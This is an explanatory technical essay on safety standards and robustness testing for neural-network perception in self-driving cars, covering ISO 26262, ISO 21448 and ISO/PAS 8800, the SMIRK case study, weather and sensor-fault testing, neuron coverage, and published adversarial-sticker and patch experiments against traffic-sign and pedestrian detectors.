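A robotaxi could hit the woman with the pushchair because a memory fault corrupts the network's parameters, because low sun dazzles the camera, or because the training images contained too few pushchairs. ISO 26262 covers the memory fault, which is a malfunction. In the other two cases everything works as built but not well enough, so ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), applies. Engineers who follow it test the scenarios they know to be dangerous, search for unknown dangerous ones, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for failures that come from how engineers trained a model, such as the one caused by too few pushchair images.

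In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) assign safety standards by component. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function as a whole and everything in it that is not an AI model, including ordinary code that prepares the images. ISO 21448 also applies if the function relies on complex sensors such as cameras.

A company that stops after ISO 26262 can overlook a hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe a car that allows hands-free driving on motorways. On a similar road beside a motorway, the perception system may wrongly place the car on the motorway and offer the function. Their hazard analysis rates severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each (S2, E2, C2). The total is 6, so the function is QM and needs no safety goal. Under ISO 21448, engineers disregard exposure at this point and must assess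 the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero.

Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for the component that decides whether the car is inside its ODD. At least 99% of its classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. They offer these figures as a proof of concept, and the two limits conflict if every wrong result counts as a false classification. The component must produce at least five results a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors. The limits are compatible only if an error has to last for some time before it counts, but the requirement includes no minimum duration. Their example of an overall target is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one every 1,000 km, so no more than one in 1,000 false classifications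 could lead to such an event.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the document behind the number 8800, arranges the work on an AI component as a lifecycle:

1. Engineers plan the safety work and outline the argument that the finished system will be safe.
2. They derive AI safety requirements from the vehicle's requirements, the expected inputs and the known weaknesses of the model.
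3. They choose the type of model and the architecture around it.
4. They specify, design, collect, check and maintain the data, and analyse how gaps in the data could cause harm.
5. They train the model, then test it alone and as part of the larger system.
6. They trace the errors they find to causes, and change the requirements, data or model.
7. After release they monitor the system, and they validate and approve any retrained version before it goes back on the road.

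Engineers repeat these steps many times, and they must be able to trace each safety requirement to the data requirements and back. If the network cannot meet a requirement, engineers return the problem to the vehicle's designers. Skoglund and colleagues explain that the designers can then narrow the operating conditions or add another kind of sensor. For example, the robotaxi company might decide not to drive at night.

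The document is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. ISO notes that it does not go into detail about particular methods such as deep neural networks, and marked it for revision in February 2026. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a 2025 survey of research and standards, found that the car industry had not yet adopted data-driven, iterative processes of this kind.

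### Rating five weaknesses for accidents and attacks

Hazard analysis normally starts from the vehicle. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) instead started from five weaknesses of the network and asked how each could affect a car that drives itself without constant supervision. They rated accidents by the method of ISO 26262 and attacks by that of the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, which combines an attack's impact with its feasibility.

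| Weakness | How it could cause an accident | How an attacker could use it | Attack risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The network misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | Placing an object it has never seen in front of the car | High |
| Inefficiency | Perception finishes too late for the car to brake | Flickering lights that slow perception down | Medium or low |
| Lack of explainability | Failures stay hidden because engineers cannot trace them | Causing errors that are hard to trace | Medium |
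| Implausible output | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | Showing the car an object with an unrealistic shape | Medium |
| Lack of robustness | A manipulated image leads to a missed detection | A sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road, or altered training images | High |

For accidents, Pavlitska and colleagues gave inefficiency, lack of explainability and lack of robustness the worst controllability rating, C3, and gave implausible output C2. They consider the effect of implausible output on safety relatively low and its security risk greater, and they describe lack of explainability as not directly hazardous. Poor generalisation and lack of robustness stand out as the weaknesses to deal with first.

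These ratings are the three researchers' own judgements, as they acknowledge. They had no incident data or wider panel of experts to check them. The ratings also differ in whether they assume a driver. False obstacles get C2 because a driver may regain control, while lack of robustness gets C3 because a car that needs no driver has nobody to take over. In a robotaxi both would be C3. The accident rating for robustness also concerns deliberately manipulated images, so the analysis doesn't show how dangerous ordinary rain or sensor noise would be.

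### Test data as a specification

Kuwajima and colleagues at DENSO proposed using the test data as the requirement. They set a share of the data and a required accuracy for each of four driving conditions. The table applies their figures to a test set of 1,000 pedestrians. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a network that exactly meets the required accuracy.

| Condition | Share | Pedestrians | Must label correctly | Margin of error |
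|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 400 | 360 (90%) | ±3 points |
| Fine night | 30% | 300 | 255 (85%) | ±4 points |
| Rainy day | 20% | 200 | 180 (90%) | ±4 points |
| Rainy night | 10% | 100 | 85 (85%) | ±7 points |

A network that meets every row labels 880 of the 1,000 correctly. A network that scores 95% by day and 77.5% by night also labels 880 correctly, but it fails the specification.

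Data collected in the proportions of real driving contain the fewest examples of the rarest conditions, which are often the dangerous ones. With 100 pedestrians on rainy nights, a score of 85% has a margin of about 7 points, so the network's true accuracy could be 78%. To reduce that margin to 3 points, engineers would need about 540 pedestrians. They can collect these extra images and still weight each condition by its real share of driving when they calculate an overall score.

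The shares are also a choice. Kuwajima and colleagues base them on the expected driving conditions, and want engineers to keep checking after release that the shares still match those conditions. Borg and colleagues based the shares in SMIRK's data on pedestrian deaths. Adult men are 39% of Sweden's population but 57% of the pedestrians killed there. The team set their share of the data at 50% instead of 57% to include more women, out of concern for fairness.

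#### Combinations and rare cases

Two kinds of weather and two times of day make four conditions, and each further property multiplies that number. To test the whole braking system, the SMIRK team varied the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. The team reduced these to 25 by pairwise testing, in which every pair of values, such as "child" and "far away", must occur in at least one test. A network that misses only distant children who are walking away from the car could pass a pairwise set of tests, because no test has to combine all three conditions.

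SMIRK's 25 scenarios cannot cover all 30 pairs of its six pedestrian appearances and five directions, because each scenario contains only one pair. In the published list, only one pedestrian, a woman in business clothes, comes straight towards the car. The team may have left out combinations that cannot end in a collision, but a child running down the middle of the road towards the car could end in one.

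Rare cases need their own list, since random collection will miss many of them. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, more than a third of randomly collected test sets of 1,000 pedestrians will contain no wheelchair user. Kuwajima and colleagues point to CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,469 things that can go wrong for computer vision, as a possible checklist. A test set could then be called complete if it covered every entry, though only for the risks that somebody had thought of.

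#### Labels and separation

If 2% of the pedestrian labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect detector scores about 98%, and engineers cannot use the set to check a requirement of 99%. A missing label is worse. In testing, correctly detecting the unlabeled pedestrian counts as a false alarm, and in training, the network learns to ignore similar people. SMIRK's data requirements therefore specify that every pedestrian must be labeled. Each bounding box must contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does so. The simulator draws these boxes automatically, but one was still far too large, apparently because of a single stray pixel below the pedestrian's arm. As a result, the network's tighter box counted as an error.

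The SMIRK team went further than keeping the frames of one video together. It used different human figures for development, for the developers' own tests and for the final verification, which engineers from another company carried out. The training data contained two men and a woman. The verification data contained a second woman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom were in the training data. This makes the test demanding, but it also means that the network had no children or construction workers to learn from.

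### SMIRK from requirements to results

The SMIRK team chose an extremely simple ODD so that they could finish a complete safety case. The car drives on a rural road with clear markings, under an overhead sun, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The system must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this requirement in two. The "if" became a requirement to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to a collision. The "only if" became a requirement to reject objects that do not resemble the training data, which a second network filters out. The numerical limits come under these two requirements, and the table compares them with the results of the independent verification on 208,884 simulated images.

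| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The figures in the first row understate the detector's performance because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Recall was 99.9% for the detector alone and 98.0% with the filter.

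SMIRK fails the limit on false detections without the filter, and it fails the team's original limit on repeated misses with the filter. That limit allowed the network to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. When the team reported its results, it applied a limit of 3% instead and concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

The network did worst with people entering or leaving the camera's view, finding 84% of them without the filter and 78% with it. Somebody stepping into the road from the side first appears this way, but the 1,031 such images are too few to affect the overall score.

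In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a woman was running towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and had hardly slowed when it struck her. This counted as a success because the test only required SMIRK to start braking.

SMIRK shows that engineers can work all the way from a hazard to a test result and publish every step. The team took the 93% from an example in the guidance it was following, a University of York method for assembling safety evidence, and confirmed in simulation that the brake worked with it. Because the figure was not derived from a tolerable number of deaths, SMIRK does not show that this process achieves an acceptable level of safety. The images also vary little apart from moving clouds, and Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in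 a real vehicle.

### Ten misses in a row

A detector rarely causes a crash by missing a pedestrian in one frame, because it can detect the person in the next one. The danger comes from missing the same person in many consecutive frames. Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 10% of frames and the camera takes ten frames a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that second, but if the errors are independent, the probability that the network misses a pedestrian in all ten frames is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.

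Now suppose that the network misses 1% of pedestrians, perhaps people in dark clothing pushing bicycles, in 90% of frames. For the average to stay at 10%, it must miss everyone else in about 9.2% of frames. The probability of missing one of the difficult pedestrians ten times running is 0.9 to the power of ten, or 35%. They are 1% of all pedestrians, so the network misses about 0.35% of all pedestrians, or one in 290, for a full second. That is 35 million times as many as before, although the average accuracy has not changed. If the car fails to brake each time this happens, the failure rate is about 800 times the limit calculated for the robotaxi, which was one failure in 230,000 encounters.

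SMIRK's results show the same kind of clustering. Within 80 m, the detector alone missed 0.14% of pedestrian images. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more misses. The measured share was 0.13%, about 70 times higher.

The filter, a network meant to reject strange objects, added 2,762 misses. Of these, 2,546 were of one figure, the construction worker, presumably because nobody like him was in the training data. The filter added 13 misses for the woman in the same data. In the running system, an object that the filter rejects once stays rejected, so the car could not recognise the worker later.

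A network that consistently misses one kind of person can meet the same requirement for average accuracy as a network whose errors are scattered. A better requirement would count pedestrians instead of frames, limit how long the network may overlook anyone within braking distance, and apply that limit separately to children, wheelchair users, construction workers and every other group on a published list. SMIRK's five-frame rule is a step in this direction, but it pools all pedestrians, so good results for a large group can hide poor results for a small one.

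Counting pedestrians instead of images also makes the evidence look much weaker. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails no more than once in 230,000 encounters, a company would need about 690,000 separate encounters without a failure. SMIRK's verification set has more than 200,000 images of pedestrians, but they come from 1,848 scenarios and show only three people.

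## Testing robustness to weather, sensor faults and unfamiliar scenes

SMIRK's filter rejected the construction worker on an empty road under an overhead sun. A robotaxi also has to detect him in heavy rain, against a low sun and through a smeared lens. Robustness is how well a network keeps performing correctly when its input is disturbed or changed. Engineers measure it by disturbing the input and counting the errors. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the network, need different tests from weather and sensor faults.

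### Building a test

The list of disturbances starts from the ODD. The robotaxi's ODD includes night driving and rain, so its engineers test darkness, low sun, wet roads and drops on the lens. They also have to decide whether to test fog, which the ODD doesn't mention. Other disturbances come from the car itself, such as a sensor that a pothole has knocked out of alignment. Because any such list is incomplete, Abrecht and colleagues advise recording data in varied real conditions, which include details that no one thought to list.

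Next, the engineers set the severity. Many benchmarks grade fog from 1 to 5, but these grades don't correspond to specific visibilities. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such grades with physical models, in which the strength of the fog depends on distance and density. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated data set of about 660 scenes, shows each scene in clear air and in fog at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m.

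Engineers can compare these visibility distances with a car's stopping distance. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which an object retains 5% of its contrast, and contrast falls exponentially with distance. A car at 50 km/h needs about 28 m to stop if it reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s². At 28 m, a pedestrian retains 60% of their contrast in the lightest of the three fogs, where visibility is 165 m (0.05^(28/165) ≈ 0.60), and 19% in the thickest.

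The engineers then run the network twice on each scene, once clean and once disturbed, so that only the disturbance differs. Such pairs are rarely available for real weather. As *FogDrive* points out, real fog comes with different light and traffic, and usually nobody has recorded the same scene in clear air.

Retained performance is a model's score under disturbance divided by its score in clean conditions. Suppose a detector retains 90% in rain, at night and in low sun, but 50% in fog. Its average is 80%, yet if it finds 96% of pedestrians in clear air, it finds only 48% in fog. A report therefore needs a separate line for each condition and each type of road user. It also needs the raw scores, because a high ratio can hide a large rise in misses. A detector whose recall falls from 98% to 93% retains 95% of its performance but misses more than three times as many people.

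Testing on unfamiliar scenes requires a different comparison, because adding rain to existing images doesn't introduce types of vehicle that were missing from the training data. Engineers can leave a whole city, season or group of people out of the training data and then test the network on it, as the SMIRK team did with its construction worker.

### Changes that should not matter

Metamorphic testing checks outputs against a rule about how they should relate, so unlike most tests, it doesn't need a known right answer. A tester who doesn't know the correct steering angle for a photograph can still require that the angle stay the same when the photograph is slightly darker and reverse when the photograph is mirrored.

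In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network turned camera images into a steering angle. The team shifted, rotated and blurred the images, changed their brightness and contrast, and added rain and fog with Photoshop filters.

The team let the steering angle vary within a limit, because requiring an identical angle would have flagged many harmless differences. The network passed on an altered image if its squared error, measured against the human driver's steering, was at most λ times its mean squared error on unaltered images. On a scale where 1 is the car's maximum steering angle of 25 degrees, a typical mean squared error was 0.06. With λ set at 5, the largest permitted error is the square root of 0.30, which is about 0.55, or about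 14 degrees.

At that setting, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 errors and, after checking them by hand, judged 130 to be false alarms. Fog produced 4,448 of the errors, 4,112 of them from a single network called Rambo. The count also depends heavily on λ. Errors in rain fell from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10, so a total of "thousands of errors" is a poor measure of how dangerous a network is. Retraining one network on two thirds of the altered rainy and foggy images reduced its error on the rest from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain.

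How well a metamorphic test finds faults depends on its rule. Fog doesn't move the road, so the steering angle can stay the same. But a careful driver slows down in fog, so the rule for speed should be that the car goes no faster than in clear air. A detector that misses the same pedestrian both times will still pass a rule that only compares the two outputs.

### Cameras, lidar and both together

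In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known benchmark of this kind for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. They simulated 27 disturbances at five severities each and tested 24 detectors, which used cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or both. The table shows the retained performance of three detectors on nuScenes-C, one of the benchmark's data sets, calculated from the published scores.

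| | Camera (BEVFormer) | Lidar (CenterPoint) | Both (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score (out of 100) | 41.65 | 59.28 | 68.45 |
| Average retained | 55% | 84% | 89% |
| Rain | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| Snow | 14% | 94% | 92% |
| Fog | 79% | 74% | 79% |
| Strong sunlight | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Part of lidar view lost | not tested | 35% | 40% |
| Error in correcting lidar for the car's motion | not tested | 19% | 40% |

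BEVFusion's average of 89% includes two faults that each cut its score by 60%. The averages also cover different disturbances, because lidar faults don't affect camera detectors, so the columns are easier to compare row by row.

A second sensor helps most when only one of the two is degraded. On another data set, KITTI-C, simulated snow degraded both sensors, and a detector that combined them (Focals Conv) retained 40% of its score for cars, while a lidar-only detector (PV-RCNN) retained 62%. Detectors generally coped better with weather on nuScenes-C, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the rain in its training data. A company therefore cannot assume that a robustness result still holds after the network is trained on different data. These figures also do not show how well the detectors find pedestrians, since the KITTI-C scores quoted here are for cars and the nuScenes-C scores average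 ten types of object.

More recent tests cover other tasks and faults. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) applies 13 combinations of camera and lidar faults to networks that map the road. *PriorEye* (2026) tests end-to-end driving with fingerprints and other lens marks, using overlays photographed with a real camera.

### End-to-end models in bad weather

An end-to-end model may not produce a list of objects to score, so testers examine the path it chooses. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path for a recorded scene and a program checks whether that path would have hit anything. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports such a test on nuScenes-C. Bad weather roughly doubled its model's average collision rate, from 0.08 in clear weather to 0.17 in simulated snow, 0.16 in rain and 0.17 in fog. The rates for an older model, SparseDrive, were higher, at 0.30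 in snow, 0.31 in rain and 0.36 in fog.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports a much larger effect. Its relative measure of collisions reached 908% for conventional end-to-end models in extreme weather, while models built around a language model stayed between 100% and 200%. The paper concludes from this that the language-driven models are safe under sensor disturbance, but a relative measure can't establish that. A model that goes from 50 collisions to 75 has a much smaller relative increase than one that goes from one to nine, yet it crashes far more often.

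Open-loop tests also leave out the consequences of a mistake. If the model steers slightly too far left, the next recorded image still shows the view from the correct position. If the model were controlling the car, the next image would be from further left, and the error could grow.

### Simulated weather and real weather

Researchers can test whether simulated weather predicts performance in real weather. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reported that detectors which did better on simulated disturbances also did better in real rain, snow and fog. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this claim separately for each type of weather. They took networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same images, and tested them on 15 simulated disturbances at medium severity,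 then on photographs taken in real snow, fog, rain and darkness.

Across the networks, the average simulated score had a correlation of 0.759 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog, and only 0.270 between simulated changes in brightness and real night scenes. Squaring these figures shows that the simulation accounts for 58% of the variation between networks overall, but 12% for fog and 7% for night. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

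Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. Their overall correlation supports using simulated disturbances to choose between networks, but their results for fog and night, which both matter a great deal to pedestrian safety, contradict the conclusion. Nor does a correlation show how many people the better network will miss. Better fog models may narrow the gap, but they are hard to check because real fog data sets are rare and small, according to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026).

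### From recordings to a moving car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) made the comparison on a public road. They fitted a Volkswagen Passat with two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network that steered from camera images. The other found obstacles without a neural network, by grouping nearby lidar points, and planned a path around them. The car drove at 20 km/h along parts of a 450 m street with parked cars and no lane markings.

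The team first applied 72 camera and lidar disturbances to recordings and measured how much each changed the output. It then added the disturbances to the live sensor data while the car was driving. Some were too slow to run live. The most detailed snow simulations took more than 20 seconds per lidar scan, but the car had only 200 milliseconds, so the team wrote simpler versions.

Errors on the recordings correlated only moderately with failures on the road (0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for the lidar system). None of the five camera disturbances with the largest errors on the recordings was among the five with the highest failure rates on the road.

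The lidar results show that detection performance on recordings and driving performance can diverge widely. Randomly deleting lidar points eliminated about a quarter of the detections in the recordings, but the car completed its route even at the strongest setting. Impulse noise eliminated less than 4% of detections, yet the car failed at all three settings. During the drives, parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the system's detections, which Lambertenghi and colleagues think disrupted the path planning. A score averaged over frames does not reveal such gaps or repeated misses of the same pedestrian.

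The team also retrained the steering network on disturbed images and drove both versions in real bad conditions, three times each.

| Condition | Original network: routes completed | Retrained network: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

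This result is much better than that of Dong and colleagues, who found that similar training methods hardly helped their detectors. But the network trained and drove on the same street and in the same car, and 12 successes in 12 bad-weather runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% (at 95% confidence).

The raindrop results also suggest that simulation can understate the effect of rain. The original network completed its route with simulated drops at full strength, but with real drops it failed every time, between 35% and 61% of the way along. The second route was longer, so the comparison isn't exact, but a company that relied on the simulated drops would have approved a network that failed with real ones.

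### Searching for failures in simulation

Testers cannot send children into the road in front of a real car, but they can simulate thousands of scenes in which a child steps out. Most random scenes are uneventful, so engineers use search programs to find the dangerous ones. The tester chooses what can vary, such as the child's starting point and the height of the sun, and how to measure danger, such as by the smallest gap between the car and the child. The program runs a batch of scenes, keeps the most dangerous, changes them slightly and repeats.

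For example, a car that needs 28 m to stop will halt 12 m short of a child who steps out 40 m ahead. The program tries shorter distances and finds that at 33 m the car stops only 5 m short. It then lowers the sun, which delays detection by half a second. The car travels another 7 m before braking and hits the child. Neither change alone would have caused a collision, and a fixed list of tests might never have combined them.

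A tester can also vary one factor at a time. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes moving one pedestrian around a street in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and scoring the network at each position. The network generally did better with closer pedestrians, but its scores were not symmetrical across the street, so something besides distance affected them. According to the post, a low score at one position may come from a combination of position, contrast and partial concealment, and varying one factor cannot separate their effects.

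Search is good at finding failures, but it does not measure how often they happen. If it produces 50 collisions in 1,000 runs, that does not mean the risk on the road is 5%, because the program is designed to produce collisions. It may also find faults in the simulator, such as unrealistic reflections on a wet road, instead of faults in the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues call simulation necessary but not sufficient, because its models of sensors and vehicles are simplified. Their correlations compare recordings with real driving, so they do not measure the size of the gap between a simulator and the road. The practical remedy is to recreate a sample of the simulated failures on a test track, with dummies in place of people, and count how many recur.

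### Neuron coverage

A single image runs nearly all of a network's code, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring test coverage by neurons, the network's small computing units, instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. If four of a network's six neurons exceed a threshold of 0 and one exceeds 0.75, coverage is 67% at the first threshold and 17% at the second. In its experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks, which left room to increase coverage.

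Tian and colleagues used neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test images activate, as a guide, combining image alterations that activated new neurons. Starting from 100 photographs, they raised one network's coverage from 46% to 88%. However, the largest part of Rambo reached 97% on the unaltered photographs, and Rambo still produced most of the errors in fog. Ordinary images can activate nearly every neuron without producing the combination of activity that an image of a child in fog would.

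*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough test of the idea. It compared coverage with the number of defects found, using 2,095 sets of test images generated for eight networks, two of which steered cars. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive link, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of the 64 results. The study counted successful adversarial attacks as defects, so it does not settle whether coverage helps to find errors in rain or fog. A short earlier paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), argued that the faults credited to high coverage probably came from the search for adversarial examples. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment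 in which retraining on coverage-guided tests raised coverage without a matching rise in quality.

More elaborate measures have their own problems. Neural Coverage, one of the most advanced, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, show that adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The inventors chose to ignore any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, the order alone lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop.

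### Children, adults and other groups

A detector's average score across all pedestrians can hide poor performance on one group, just as an average across all weather can hide poor performance in fog. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues labelled the ages of about 20,000 pedestrians in street images and ran eight research detectors on them. The proportion of children that the detectors missed was about 20% higher than the proportion of adults they missed. A company has no reason to assume that its own detector detects both groups equally well, although the study did not test the detectors in any particular robotaxi.

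Size probably explains part of the difference. A 1.1 m child at 28 m appears as tall in the image as a 1.75 m adult at 45 m. Engineers can test whether size is the cause by comparing children and adults who are equally tall in the image. To assess safety, they should compare them at equal distances, because the car needs as much room to stop for a child as for an adult.

Disturbances can widen the gap in detection rates between adults and children. For example, if a detector finds 98% of adults and 94% of children in clear daylight, but 90% of adults and 70% of children on rainy nights, it retains 92% of its daylight performance for adults and 74% for children. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the combined figure is 90%, which barely reflects the larger drop for children.

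A simulator can supply the missing cases by replacing an adult with a child, or a walker with a wheelchair user, while keeping the rest of the scene the same. This allows a metamorphic test, in which a car that detects the original pedestrian must also detect the replacement. Testers then have to confirm any difference with real images, since a simulated child may be unrealistic in ways that affect the network.

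### Choosing the tests and reading a pass

Paired tests on recordings should come first because they are easy enough to repeat after every retraining. The company should set a separate limit for each condition and group before it sees the results. It needs real recordings for fog and darkness, because simulated images predict real performance so poorly in those conditions. Metamorphic tests suit large collections of unlabelled images, while simulation search is better for finding dangerous combinations of conditions. Neither method needs a target for neuron coverage, given the evidence against that measure.

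Testers should then inject some of the disturbances into a real car on a closed track. These must include a few that looked mild on the recordings, because the Passat sometimes failed on those.

Passing these tests shows only that a car can handle the conditions the testers chose. Abrecht and colleagues note that some gap between the test data and the real ODD always remains, and that rare events can matter as much as common ones when they are severe. Disturbances can also occur together, and a network that handles glare or a dirty lens alone may fail when it meets both. For these reasons, ISO 21448 requires companies to keep monitoring their cars after release, and the car needs a way to detect unfamiliar input while driving.

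A pass also doesn't establish how often the car will hit someone, which depends partly on how common each condition is. Suppose the robotaxi fails to brake for one pedestrian in 20,000 on rainy nights and one in a million otherwise, and a tenth of its encounters with pedestrians happen on rainy nights. Overall, it fails once in about 170,000 encounters, which is worse than the limit of one in 230,000 calculated earlier. Rainy nights account for 85% of the failures, so the company could meet the limit by improving the car's performance on rainy nights or by not operating it then.

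## Testing robustness to deliberate attack, and proving it mathematically

Unlike rain or fog, an attacker can search for a network's weaknesses and use them to build an adversarial example, an input altered to fool the network. Let x be an image, written as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, for which the network's answer f(x) is correct. Let δ be a list of changes to those values, with size at most ε. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x + δ) differs from f(x).

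Researchers usually measure the size of δ by the largest change to any one value, or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit of 2/255 on the largest change lets each value move by two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, too small a change to notice. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by the largest radius within which the network still answers correctly.

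Such small changes can matter because an image contains so many values. Suppose a network's score for "pedestrian" were a weighted sum of 150,528 brightness values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. If every value changed by one step at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.015. If every change pushed the score the same way, it would move by 5.9, nearly 400 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like such a sum over short distances, so a test with random noise reveals little about the worst case. Ordinary training also optimizes for correct answers on the training images without restricting how the network responds to images close to them.

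*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) proposes 50 audit requirements, including one that performance stay within an allowed worst-case error, whether the cause is weather or an attack. The team, from Germany's information security office, the car supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV, marked this requirement "highly recommended" at every automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D.

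### From altered stop signs to production cars

A digital attack changes the pixel values after the camera has recorded them, so the attacker needs access to the car's data. A physical attack changes an object in the street and has to keep working as the distance, angle and light vary.

The best-known physical experiment, posted online in 2017 and published in 2018, used a real stop sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white stickers made a network mistake the sign for a different one in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. That network only had to classify the sign, whereas a car must first find it in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that such signs did not, at the time, fool standard detectors, which do both.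 *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the dispute and adds that attacks that work digitally often fail on physical objects.

Later attacks did fool detectors. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector analysed phone video filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. It detected a pedestrian holding a blank sheet of paper, with confidence above 0.9, but missed the same pedestrian when the paper had a pattern printed on it. The experiment tested one network with one camera, without lidar, tracking or braking, so it doesn't show that a complete autonomous car would have hit the pedestrian.

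The best evidence on production cars comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025. The team tested three published methods of hiding signs from recognition systems on four recent car models from popular brands. They drove past altered stop and speed limit signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times for each of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

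The car displayed the correct sign every time in 28 combinations and failed every time in the other two, which both involved one car's stop-sign function. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks designed on one network and tried on another. The low average understates the risk for the vulnerable model, on which two of the methods worked in all six runs. Three failed attempts are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible (at 95% confidence) with an attack that works up to 63% of the time. The tests covered driver-assistance displays, so the results don't carry over directly to robotaxis.

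### Remembering a sign

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept signs in memory after they were out of view. When the team showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, these three still reacted as though the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, whereas creating a false sign requires it to work only once.

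Wang and colleagues expressed this as a formula. They divided the approach into m stretches and assumed that the attack works in each with probability x. A hidden sign then stays hidden throughout with probability xᵐ, and a false sign appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. If x is 50% and m is 5, these probabilities are 3% and 97%. Using success rates measured at different distances, the team found that one hiding method's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. Another method reached 45.1% when hiding signs and 87.6% when creating false stop signs. For a car that brakes automatically for signs, the greater danger may therefore be braking for a sign that isn't there.

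The formula assumes that the stretches are independent, but a pattern that fools a network at 20 m may well fool it at 15 m too. The same assumption made repeated misses of a pedestrian look so improbable. Memory also does not explain the differences between the four cars. The car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car they fooled had it. Memory is less useful for pedestrians than for stop signs, because a pedestrian's stored position soon goes out of date.

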